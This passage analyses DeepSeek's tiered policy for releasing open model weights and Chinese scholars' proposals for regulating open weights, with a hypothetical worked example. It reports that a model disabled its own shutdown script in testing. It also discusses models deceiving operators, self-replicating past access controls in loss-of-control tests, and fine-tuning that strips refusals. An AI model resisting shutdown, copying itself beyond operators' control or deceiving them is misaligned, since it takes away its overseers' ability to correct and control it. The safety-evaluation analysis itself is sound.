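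DeepSeek's conditions for releasing weights appear in a 12-page summary of its policy on "systemic risk", its term for frontier risk. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) repeats a description of the policy as China's first frontier risk policy designed specifically for open-weight distribution. Z.ai had helped write guidance on the same subject a month earlier, but it was not binding on companies.

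### From tests to a decision

DeepSeek assesses each model in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The hosted service and the weights need separate approvals because, according to Yicai, the hosted service has filters that people who download the weights do not get. A model that DeepSeek clears for its website may therefore still be unfit for release as open weights.

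According to Cheng Qian (2026), in *DeepSeek Just Rewrote the Rules* (title translated), testers ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in that channel reduce the risk to an acceptable level. For example, a model may be able to deceive its operators but rarely try. This difference matters a great deal for loss of control but less for misuse, because a criminal supplies the intention and needs only the model's ability.

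Before publishing a model's weights, DeepSeek tests the model without its service-side safeguards. Cheng lists this test as a condition for L2, the middle of the policy's three tiers, but Yicai and TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) report that it applies to every model whose weights DeepSeek plans to publish.

Press accounts of the policy do not mention tests after hostile fine-tuning, which Concordia AI and Z.ai had recommended a month earlier, so DeepSeek may be testing only the unmodified weights.

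DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading closed models, and assigns a tier in each risk area:

| Tier | How the model compares in that area | What DeepSeek must do before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Complete the ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At least level with the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | Carry out a red-line analysis, apply safeguards strictly, consider a staged release and get the ethics committee's approval |
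| L3 | At least level with the leading closed models | Show and record a safety margin below the red line, and get the committee's approval |

Yicai describes DeepSeek's tiers as levels of capability, while Cheng describes L1 as a level of risk. By Cheng's description, a capable model that reliably refuses harmful requests could get a lower tier than a weaker model that refuses nothing, which would make little sense for published weights.

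In a red-line analysis, DeepSeek estimates how close a model comes to the red lines, using the categories in version 2.0 of the framework by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. The framework is voluntary, but its adoption by China's best-known open-weight developer gives it some practical effect.

DeepSeek also promises a written risk estimate covering how severe each harm would be, how likely it is, and how uncertain the estimate is and why. The estimate includes both the model's marginal and cumulative contributions to the risk.

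If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek will not go ahead with the release. According to Phoenix Technology, it could pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability.

### The safeguards at L2

At L2, DeepSeek promises to prioritize safeguards that still work after release. This is the right priority for open weights, but the measures Cheng lists vary widely in how well they would last.

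Before training, DeepSeek checks where its data comes from and filters the text. Filtering is the most durable of the measures if it removes dangerous material, such as laboratory instructions for enhancing a virus. But the description of the filtering is general enough to cover ordinary cleaning, such as removing duplicates and spam. DeepSeek also trains its models to behave safely, but others can undo this training by fine-tuning.

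The remaining measures depend largely on the goodwill of those who download the model. DeepSeek says its licences and acceptable-use terms will cover the harms in all four areas. ChinaTechNews expects DeepSeek to keep using the MIT License, which forbids no particular use, so the company would have to prohibit uses in separate terms. After release, DeepSeek will follow public reports and research about the model and accept complaints through a published contact address. It may learn about misuse this way, but only after the harm has begun.

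Even at L2, DeepSeek promises only to consider staged release. Z.ai had already staged the release of GLM-5.3 without a published policy requiring it.

### A worked example

As a hypothetical example, suppose DeepSeek finishes a new model that trails the best open model in biology, chemistry and manipulation. It is better at hacking than the best open model but worse than the best closed ones. It matches the best closed models in the abilities that matter for loss of control, such as copying itself to other machines.

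| Risk area | Result for the invented model | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological risks | Below the best open model | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | Below the best open model | L1 |
| Cyberattack | Between the best open and closed models | L2 |
| Loss of control | Level with the leading closed models | L3 |

DeepSeek can decide on the hosted service first. Its testers find that the filters block most requests for help with attacks. The company can also limit which tools the model can use and shut the service down if something goes wrong. It judges the remaining risk acceptable and opens the model to customers. The L3 result does not prevent this, because the strict rule at L3 applies to publishing weights.

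Reviewing the weights for release takes longer. The model needs only the ordinary assessment for biology and manipulation, but for hacking, the testers remove its filters and estimate how much it would help someone attack a target such as a water company. They find it can exploit known flaws but gets stuck when it has to link several break-ins. The committee will approve the weights on hacking grounds if security teams get the model three weeks early.

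The loss-of-control tests decide whether DeepSeek releases the weights. Suppose the red line is a model that can copy itself to outside machines and keep running there against its operators' wishes. If the model copies itself only when testers give it the passwords, and fails every time it meets ordinary access controls, the testers record a safety margin and the committee approves the release. If it gets past those controls in three of 50 attempts, DeepSeek could hardly claim a comfortable margin, so the weights stay private.

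The strictest test result applies to the whole release, because anyone who downloads the weights gets all of the model's capabilities. DeepSeek cannot release the model's biology capabilities while withholding its ability to copy itself. It could offer the model only through its own service, retrain it and test again, or publish a weaker version.

Loss of control is a slightly odd obstacle here, since Tse and colleagues left it off their list of risks that openness makes worse. Caution is still reasonable, because DeepSeek cannot switch off a misbehaving copy of its model in someone else's data centre.

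### How a rival's release can change the tier

A model's tier depends on how it compares with other models, so it can change even if the model doesn't. Suppose a new DeepSeek model scores 60 on a hacking test, while the best open model scores 55 and the best closed model scores 80. The new model is at L2. If a rival releases an open-weight model that scores 65 a week later, DeepSeek's model moves to L1 and no longer needs a red-line analysis or the committee's approval for its hacking capability.

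This is defensible in terms of marginal risk, since attackers can already download the model that scores 65. But a single score leaves out much of what makes a model useful to an attacker. The model that scores 60 would add to the danger if it ran on a tenth of the hardware, or if it were much better at the one step where the rival model fails.

If several laboratories adopted the rule, only the leader would have to carry out a red-line analysis. If it published a model that scored 70 after a careful review, every competitor with a model that scored 69 or less could then publish at L1. This works reasonably well as long as each leader is careful, because the followers benefit from a real review. But nobody can recall published weights, so the score below which models are exempt from review can only go up.

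The arrangement fails if one developer is careless or never adopts the rule. If that developer publishes a model that scores 90, well past the point where a red-line analysis would have stopped the release, every other developer may then treat a model that scores 85 as L1. The least cautious developer would in effect set the standard for the others, and a company that had held back a model on safety grounds would have a strong commercial reason to release it immediately.

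A red-line analysis should prevent this, because a red line does not depend on what rivals have done. If a model can guide an untrained person through making a nerve agent, it crosses the line whether it ranks first or fifth. But DeepSeek promises the analysis only at L2 and L3, so a rival's reckless release would move the model to L1 and remove the check when it was most needed.

Two parts of the policy offer some protection. L1 models still have to pass a safety assessment, and DeepSeek's promise not to release a model with unacceptable remaining risk does not seem to be limited to the higher tiers. The estimate of cumulative risk could also reveal that the fifth dangerous model makes things worse than the first four did. Both protections depend on DeepSeek noticing a problem that its own tiers have classified as routine. Requiring a red-line analysis for any model above a fixed level of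 capability, whatever its rank, would be safer.

The boundary between L2 and L3 moves too. A model that matches the best closed models in May might trail them by September, so DeepSeek could move a model from L3 to L2 by delaying its release. The delay would give defenders some time, but if the stronger closed models are well guarded, releasing the weights in September would still give criminals capabilities they didn't have before.

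A slowdown in the United States would have the opposite effect. Yicai reports that Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January, and that OpenAI had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards. If the leading closed labs stop advancing while DeepSeek catches up, more of DeepSeek's models will reach L3, and the policy would restrain DeepSeek most when it was about to overtake those labs.

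A model's level also depends on which closed models DeepSeek compares it with. ChinaTechNews describes them as leading models available through an API. Some of the most capable American models are available only to vetted organisations. If DeepSeek includes those, its models will reach L3 later, and one could surpass every model the public can use and still be at L2.

### Expert judgement and self-enforcement

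DeepSeek relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numerical limits, according to ChinaTechNews. That is defensible, because tests go out of date quickly and a number can give a false impression of precision. But someone still has to decide which tests represent hacking skill and how close two scores must be to count as equal. In Z.ai's tests that summer, DeepSeek's V4 Pro nearly matched GLM-5.3 at finding flaws but was well behind it at building attacks. A committee could put such a model at L2 based on the first test or at L1 based on the second.

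The safety margin at L3 is the hardest judgement. Cheng asks how anyone will quantify it, and the policy does not seem to include a method. For hacking, DeepSeek might compare how far a model gets in a simulated attack with how far would be unacceptable. For biology, the company would have to use laboratory questions to infer how much real help the model gives, and the margin could easily be smaller than the error in that estimate.

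Outsiders will see only part of DeepSeek's reasoning. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* describes the L3 records as internal, and DeepSeek has not promised to publish its full analyses of safety margins. It does promise a model card with every general-purpose model. The card will confirm that DeepSeek assessed the model under the policy, list the risk areas covered, summarise the results (including any from outside testers), and give the reasons for the release.

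The model card would give outsiders something to dispute if it reported how the model performed without filters and why the committee thought this acceptable, but not if it stated only that the model had passed. ChinaTechNews expects that organisations subject to rules such as the European Union's AI Act will need to run their own tests before using the weights in high-risk work.

The ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. They come from DeepSeek's management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the company may invite outside experts. DeepSeek requires the teams that evaluate models to be independent of those that manage releases.

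Keeping the evaluators separate protects the test results from people who want an early launch. It protects the release decision less, because the committee includes people from the teams that build and sell the models. An outside voting member or a promise to publish dissenting opinions would be a stronger check. DeepSeek describes the policy as an internal framework, and no regulator or outside auditor appears to have the power to enforce it. China's draft export controls would not provide an outside check either, because they offer automatic licences for open releases.

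Yicai doubts that companies will keep self-imposed safety promises that conflict with their commercial interests. The doubt is fair, and the conflict could come quickly. A model at L3 would by definition be among the best in the world at something, so releasing it would bring DeepSeek more attention than any other release.

### The case for openness

DeepSeek restates its commitment to publishing weights and presents the policy as a way to keep doing so. The company argues that open weights speed up research, support economic innovation and let outsiders examine how a model behaves. Organisations that run a model themselves can keep their data under local control. They can also adapt the model for their own defence, which makes them less dependent on any one closed supplier.

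Most of these benefits do not require the newest model. A hospital can run an L1 model while keeping its records on its own machines, and a university can study one. Defence is the best reason to publish at L2 or L3, because a security team facing attackers with strong tools needs strong tools too. But DeepSeek could give those teams early access without giving everyone the weights.

Early reactions came mainly from the technology press, which treated the policy as a change of direction. Cheng contrasts DeepSeek's attempt to manage risk before publication with OpenAI's and Anthropic's moves to slow down, and calls the policy only a starting point. Cheng also raises the problem of measuring margins, and questions whether DeepSeek will keep testing models without filters and respond in time to warning signs after a release. ChinaTechNews points out that users abroad may only be able to use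 DeepSeek's best future models through its API.

### What the policy shows before anyone has used it

By early December, DeepSeek had not announced a release decided under the policy, so the document is evidence only of what the company is willing to promise in public. It is fairly good evidence of that. Before December, DeepSeek could have withheld a model without breaking any stated rule, or published one without explaining why it was safe. Now an unexplained release would contradict its own policy.

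The policy is also unusually good evidence of the influence of openness. DeepSeek sets a separate procedure for weights, tests them without the filters that downloaders will not have, and prefers safeguards that last after release. A company worried only about capability would not have needed any of these. The timing suggests that other pressures also contributed. The policy came out eight days after Concordia AI published its assessment of V4 Pro, in which the model sometimes disabled its own shutdown script.

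The policy might well have made no difference to the release of V4 Pro. Concordia AI found the model's dangerous capabilities to be below those of the best open models in every area it tested. If DeepSeek assigned tiers by capability, V4 Pro would be at L1 in all of them, and the company could publish the weights without a red-line analysis or a committee vote, despite the model's weak safeguards.

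GLM-5.3 would have been a harder case. CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model for hacking, so it would have been at least L2 under DeepSeek's rules before its release. The first real test of the policy will be a DeepSeek model that reaches that level. Releasing that model would not prove that the company had ignored the risk, since a careful review can end in approval. For readers to judge the review, the model card would have to show which results could have stopped the release and how close the model came to them.

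## Arguments and proposals from Chinese scholars and researchers

Chinese engineers and legal scholars who discussed open weights in 2026 mostly accepted that nobody can withdraw a model's weights once they are published. Some still argued that openness improves safety overall, and others argued that the danger is tolerable for now. Several legal scholars wanted controls that tighten as models become more capable, and at least one wanted the government to ban the publication of certain weights.

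### Openness as a source of safety

Three Chinese companies defended openness at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen on 3 November 2026. China Youth Daily's *In Wuzhen, a Conversation on the Future of Open-Source AI* (2026, title translated) lists the speakers as Gao Xi, a research engineer at DeepSeek; Liu Dayiheng, who leads Alibaba's work on its Qwen language models; Feng Wen, MiniMax's chief architect; and John Higgins, chair of the International AI Governance Association.

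Liu made the fullest case that openness helps safety. According to Zhejiang Online's report of the same discussion, Liu argued that public weights let researchers anywhere study how a model works, deliberately attack it and look for faults. Liu also expects open models to get better at defending networks, so organisations can install them for protection.

The argument about inspection has some force, since Anthropic could measure how little it took to remove GLM-5.3's refusals only because Z.ai had published the weights. But Liu conceded at Wuzhen that nobody can recall a faulty open model after its release, and that people who have the weights can bypass its safeguards.

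A developer can also let researchers inspect a model without publishing it, by giving a chosen group full access before release. Once it publishes the model, it no longer chooses who inspects it. Few companies would invite a competitor to inspect their model, but publication lets competitors do so anyway, as Anthropic did with GLM-5.3.

Even so, inspectors learn less from weights than they might hope. Higgins described a friend, the chairman of a bank, who was anxious about using open-source AI because the bank could not tell where a model had come from. With the weights, the bank's engineers can test the model, but they cannot determine what data it was trained on or who chose that data.

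The argument that open weights help defenders is strongest for organisations that no American company would put on its list of trusted users. A hospital in a poor country is unlikely to get early access to Mythos, but it can use GLM-5.3, or hire a local firm to use it, to look for security flaws in its own systems. Z.ai's search for flaws in other people's software is weaker evidence, because the security teams were working with Z.ai and could have had the same access without the weights being published.

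Feng said that companies adapting an open model to their own industry work out together how to use it safely. That should make the model more reliable for a bank or a factory, but it does not stop a fraud gang from adapting the same model.

Gao's main reason for openness was speed. DeepSeek wants artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people across most kinds of thinking) to arrive as soon as possible, and Gao called time the real opponent. If such a system could find a cure for a cancer, each year of delay would mean more deaths. DeepSeek therefore publishes new methods so that the rest of the field can test and improve them.

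On that view, a few weeks of safety testing would do little harm unless every laboratory delayed every release by the same amount. Faster progress also brings dangerous capabilities sooner and leaves defenders less time to prepare. Guangming Online's *AI Wuzhen Dialogue* (2026, title translated) reports that Gao thought openness might worsen AI's safety problems, though closed models have them too, and that DeepSeek was looking into restricting some capabilities. The company published its release policy a month later.

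### The computing barrier

On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, an engineer at Zhipu (Z.ai) told Cheung and Wang that publishing model weights changes little, because few people can run the largest models and the United States already has better ones.

According to AI Safety in China, Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, legal scholars at Tongji University in Shanghai, think open models do not urgently need regulation yet, but that this could change quickly if capabilities jump.

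How high the barrier is depends partly on memory. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, and a computer has to hold nearly all of them in memory to run the model at a useful speed. Developers can shrink a model by storing each parameter less precisely, with fewer bits:

| Bits per parameter | Memory for GLM-5.3's weights | Memory for Kimi K3's weights |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | about 1,500 GB | about 5,600 GB |
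| 8 | about 750 GB | about 2,800 GB |
| 4 | about 380 GB | about 1,400 GB |
| 2.5 | about 235 GB | about 875 GB |

At about 2.5 bits per parameter, GLM-5.3 would just fit on an expensive desktop computer with 256 GB of memory, so running it would not require a data centre. Kimi K3 would still need several such machines. The engineer's argument is therefore stronger for Kimi K3, which had just come out, than for GLM-5.3, which Zhipu released six weeks later.

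Compression makes a model less accurate, and small losses add up over a long task. Suppose the full model gets each step of an attack right 99% of the time and the compressed one 97%. Over 100 steps, the full model has about a 37% chance of making no mistakes and the compressed one about 5%. A model can often notice a mistake and try again, so the real difference may be smaller. But the scores that CAISI and Anthropic reported for GLM-5.3 do not measure how well a heavily compressed copy would do.

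A desktop computer is also slow. At ten tokens a second, an attack that takes two million tokens would run for more than two days, and ten attempts would take over three weeks. A criminal could still attack one target this way, but attacking a thousand companies at once would require rented servers.

The barrier is even lower for smaller models. GLM-5.3-Flash, which produced a working attack on Chrome in Anthropic's tests, would need about 160 GB at four bits per parameter.

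The engineer also measured harm by a demanding standard, whether anyone could threaten China's national security. A gang that shut down one foreign hospital would not meet that standard, though frontier safety plans would count the attack as a harm.

The other half of the argument is that Chinese models trail American ones. Cheung and Wang report that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that the shortage of computing power put China two years behind. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, had said in January that the gap might not have narrowed at all. But foreign tests of Chinese models' hacking skill found a lag of only months, so defenders relying on Liang's figure would greatly overestimate their time to prepare.

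Even if open models lag closed ones by only months, the gap may still be useful. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a post on the American blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that if closed models were kept under control and open ones were not, six months would be long enough for the closed models to give warning and help people prepare. Its argument is more tentative about human misuse.

Four weeks after the interview, Zhipu withheld GLM-5.3's weights because of the model's hacking skills. That counts against its engineer's claim that publication changes little, since withholding the weights would then have little point. But one engineer does not speak for the company, and GLM-5.3 may have changed minds there.

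### Controls that rise with capability

In May 2026 the Intellectual Property Court of the Supreme People's Court held a roundtable at which Chen Bing, of Nankai University, proposed three levels of control. Cheung and Wang describe them as follows:

- developers of basic and general-purpose open-source technology would file it with regulators;
- strategic and frontier technology would face real export controls and a security assessment;
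- core technology that bears on national security would in principle stay closed, or open only in a limited way under strict control.

Chen sorts technology by its importance to the state rather than by the harm a criminal could do with it. A model that designed excellent computer chips would be strategically important but of little use to a terrorist. Chen's scheme could restrict it more tightly than a cheaper model good at writing ransomware.

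Another speaker at the roundtable, Gu Lingyun of Peking University, worried that neither the developer nor the regulator can track published model files once people modify and redistribute them. Gu also described China's open weights as "digital infrastructure" with implications for sovereignty. These views are compatible, since someone who thinks a ministry should be able to run a model without depending on its supplier can still want the model checked before its public release.

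Liao and Zhang Taolüe sort models by the risk of their spreading. A model poses limited risk if its capabilities are low or its distribution is restricted, and medium risk if it has both harmless and harmful uses but someone can still control who gets it. It poses high risk if it is very capable and would be a serious threat in malicious hands. Their scheme suits open weights better than TC260's grading because it considers how a developer releases a model.

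They found that China lacked good ways to assess the risks of open models, track their spread, and detect backdoors in foreign ones. They proposed a permanent Open Source AI Risk Assessment Centre, where companies, safety specialists and regulators would agree on common methods and standards.

Such a centre could fix a weakness in Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3, since the company does not seem to have told anyone what test result would have stopped the release. If the centre set that result in advance, outsiders could tell whether the company had respected it. But the centre would have to test models before release and have enough computing power to retrain them, and companies with models awaiting approval would help to write its methods.

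Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei are harder to classify. Cheung and Wang count Zhang among the supporters of tiered regulation, but Zhang and Xu's *From Open-Source Code to Open Weights* (2026) is mainly about making open weights more useful. They see publishing weights as a strategy for spreading Chinese technology, protecting China's independence and getting round American law. They complain that the licences often depart from the traditional spirit of open source, so that models are open in name more than in fact. They want better law, shared infrastructure and management by developer communities, so that everyone can build on open weights.

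GLM-5.3's licence, which includes a security review for the largest hosting companies, illustrates the mismatch. Removing that condition would make the model more open, but it would also remove one of the few ways to require a large host to filter requests.

### Weights that should never be published

Huang Li proposes a negative list of models that developers would be barred from publishing under any conditions. According to Cheung and Wang, the list would cover any model whose weights someone could use to work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons, or to find vulnerabilities in computer systems.

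Huang's rule on biological and chemical weapons is easier to defend than the one on hacking. If a model could guide an untrained person through making a new pathogen, a staged release would be a poor substitute for a ban. But almost any good programming model can find some vulnerabilities, and programmers use such models to repair their own code. Read literally, the hacking rule would forbid publishing DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 and probably many far weaker models. It would need a threshold, such as the ability to build complete attacks on well-defended software, and officials would then face the same measurement problems as with tiers.

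Defenders of openness often reply that a ban in one country achieves little because developers elsewhere will publish something similar. This argument is weaker for China than for most countries because the most capable open model for hacking in autumn 2026 was Chinese. A Chinese ban could have kept that level of capability out of criminals' hands for at least some months.

Some foreign analysts think Beijing may eventually ban open releases. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) quotes Mark Witzke, who studies US-China technology policy at the University of California San Diego, as saying that China might find models like Mythos "too dangerous to be released, especially in open form". His comment came in July, and the draft export controls of October were milder on open releases.

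### How the proposals would treat GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 is a useful test because it was unusually good at hacking, still trailed the best closed models, and had real value for defenders:

| Proposal | Likely treatment of GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|
| Chen Bing | Security assessment and export controls, or no full release if officials thought its hacking skills bore on national security |
| Liao and Zhang Taolüe | Medium risk while Z.ai controlled access, high risk with the weights public |
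| Zhang Huibin and Xu | Publication, with a clearer licence and better management afterwards |
| Huang Li | No publication of the weights |

Chen and Huang might agree on the outcome for different reasons. Chen's scheme would let officials keep the model in China because it was valuable, while Huang's would keep it private because it was dangerous. If Z.ai asked to sell the closed model to a foreign government, Chen's export controls could block the sale, but Huang's list would not, because it covers only publication.

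Under Liao and Zhang Taolüe's scheme, a model changes risk tier when its developer uploads the weights. A regulator would therefore have to judge GLM-5.3 by the risk it would pose after publication. If the regulator instead assessed the service Z.ai was running in mid-August, it would find a medium-risk model and might approve the release. DeepSeek avoids this confusion in its December policy by approving the weights separately from the hosted service.

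### The objection to grading models

Liu Dayiheng told the Wuzhen audience that grading models by capability could not solve the problem at its root, because people may underestimate what today's models can do and better methods of further training may make those models much more capable in a few years. A regulator could put a model in a harmless tier, let its developer publish the weights, and later find that others had made it dangerous through further training.

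GLM-5.3 strongly supports the first part of this argument, because Z.ai made it from GLM-5.2 by further training alone. An assessment of what GLM-5.2 could do in June would have missed how much better at attacks it could become. Z.ai had published GLM-5.2's weights, so any other group with enough skill and computing power could have tried similar training.

But this is a better reason to grade models cautiously than not to grade them. If tests tend to underestimate a model, the evaluator can train it further before release, see how much its skills improve, and leave a margin for methods that nobody has invented yet. This takes more work than asking the model questions, and the margin may still be too narrow, but it would catch some models that would pass an ordinary test.

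*Ethical Governance Challenges of Open Source Models for Disruptive Technologies*, a Chinese paper on AI and synthetic biology, recommends updating risk grades as knowledge changes. This works well for a hosted service, which a company can restrict when the grade goes up. If the weights are already published, the company can only warn people and stop the next release.

Liu would rely more on laws, industry norms and infrastructure outside the model. For example, a rule requiring ModelScope to remove copies trained for crime would make them harder for beginners to find, whatever tier the original model was in. It would do little about a copy on a private server abroad, and Liu does not seem to have suggested any measure outside the model that would address such copies.

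A grading system would burden Alibaba more than most companies. China Youth Daily reports that Alibaba has published more than 470 Qwen models, with over four billion downloads. This burden is a reason to be wary of Liu's conclusion, but the warning about hidden potential is sound regardless of its source.

### Open source in draft laws and in court

China has no general AI law, but two groups of scholars have each drafted one. Zhou Hui, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, led the drafting of the Model Law on Artificial Intelligence. Zhang Linghan directs the Institute of AI Law at the China University of Political Science and Law, where scholars published a separate draft in 2024. Zhou and Zhang have both written papers on open-source AI and support tiered regulation.

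Zhou began writing on the subject before R1, with a 2024 article on the legal governance of open-source models. In another 2024 article, on how AI companies govern the risks of their own models, Zhou listed several weaknesses: internal bodies that lack authority and represent too few people, vague ethical rules, too little computing power for testing, and a bias towards the company's interests. Some of the same criticism could apply to DeepSeek's ethics committee, which is drawn mainly from the company's staff.

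Both groups gave more attention to extreme risks in spring 2026. AI Safety in China reports that the Academy's plan for version 4.0 of the Model Law would require foundation model developers to monitor, assess and take technical measures against catastrophic risks, including loss of control. The other group called for frontier safety standards, emergency procedures and clear responsibility for extreme risks, including misuse. These duties would also apply to closed models, so they are weak evidence that open release changed the scholars' thinking.

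They could still be hard on open developers, who cannot monitor private copies of their models. Unless the final law exempts these developers from part of the duty, they could not lawfully publish some models.

In an opinion on AI disputes published on 7 September 2026, the Supreme People's Court told judges to give developers of open-source software appropriate relief from liability for infringement. According to Yicai, judges should consider the type of licence, the limits on users' rights, the developer's safety measures and how much the developer disclosed. If a developer gives away some of the code modules needed to build AI software and publicly explains their functions and safety risks, a court may find the developer not liable when someone else uses them to infringe.

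Xiao Youdan, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told Yicai that liability for open-source software had previously been unclear. Chinese law became more explicitly favourable to open source on this point after R1. But the relevant passage belongs to a discussion of intellectual property, and it may not protect a company whose model helped someone make a weapon. It is also uncertain whether weights count as code modules, since Zhang Huibin and Xu stress that weights and code are technically different.

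The court's officials reason that people who give software away should have a lighter duty of care because they earn nothing from the licence and have little control over what others do with it. Frontier safety researchers conclude from the same lack of control that the developer should be more careful, because the decision to publish is the last one it can make. Both conclusions make sense for the harms they deal with, since a court can order compensation for a copied picture but cannot reverse an epidemic.

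The disclosure condition could still help safety, because a company that wanted the exemption would have a reason to describe its model's dangers publicly. Z.ai and others have often done so only briefly.

### Whom these arguments represent

None of these scholars makes policy. The Model Law is independent research that neither the legislature nor the State Council requested. The roundtable took place at a court, which cannot set export rules. Still, ideas from such meetings sometimes spread beyond them. By late July, the state-run account Yuyuan Tantian was explaining tiered control to a general audience, and the draft export controls followed in October.

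Company speakers have more to lose. The theme of the Wuzhen conference included openness and open source, and China's leader had endorsed open source that summer, so an engineer from Alibaba or DeepSeek was unlikely to call for a ban there. Press accounts of the discussion do not mention anyone naming a model that should have stayed private or a test result that would stop a release. They also do not mention Alibaba's API income, which had given the company a reason to keep Qwen3-Max closed.

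Coverage of the conference also varied by outlet. Xinhua's long report, which the Supreme People's Court reposted on its website, says only that openness had led Gao, Liu and others to think more about safety and governance. It omits Liu's admission that nobody can recall open weights once they are released, and Gao's remark that openness might make safety problems worse. The subject was not forbidden, since China Youth Daily and Guangming Online, which are also official outlets, printed both points between them. Xinhua may have had less room for it in a report that also covered robots and quantum computers.

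Scholars seem freer to propose restrictions but may be less free to say that a particular Chinese company has been reckless. Huang's call for a negative list came from research supported by a major state fund, and Chen spoke at the country's highest court. Their proposals, as described by Cheung and Wang and by AI Safety in China, are about types of models and don't name any company that broke a sensible rule.

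Specialists in frontier risk form a separate community. Besides Zhou Bowen and Xue Lan, the speakers at Concordia AI's Shanghai forum in July 2026 included Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI pioneer who warns of the technology's dangers, and Amandeep Singh Gill, the United Nations envoy for technology. People who agree to speak at such a forum probably worry more about frontier risk than the average Chinese engineer does. Zhou Bowen's views carry extra weight because Zhou also chairs TC260's AI safety group, but a speaker with an official post has more reason to stay close to official language.

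Concordia AI returned to the question on 30 September with Gabriel Wagner's essay *China is open-sourcing its best AI models. Is that safe?*, which examines how China weighs the risks and benefits. Its newsletter is in English and reaches many foreign readers, so its choice of subjects reflects what foreigners ask about China more than what Chinese officials discuss among themselves. The anonymous Zhipu engineer's views may be closer to ordinary opinion inside the companies, since anonymity reduces the need to sound patriotic or responsible.
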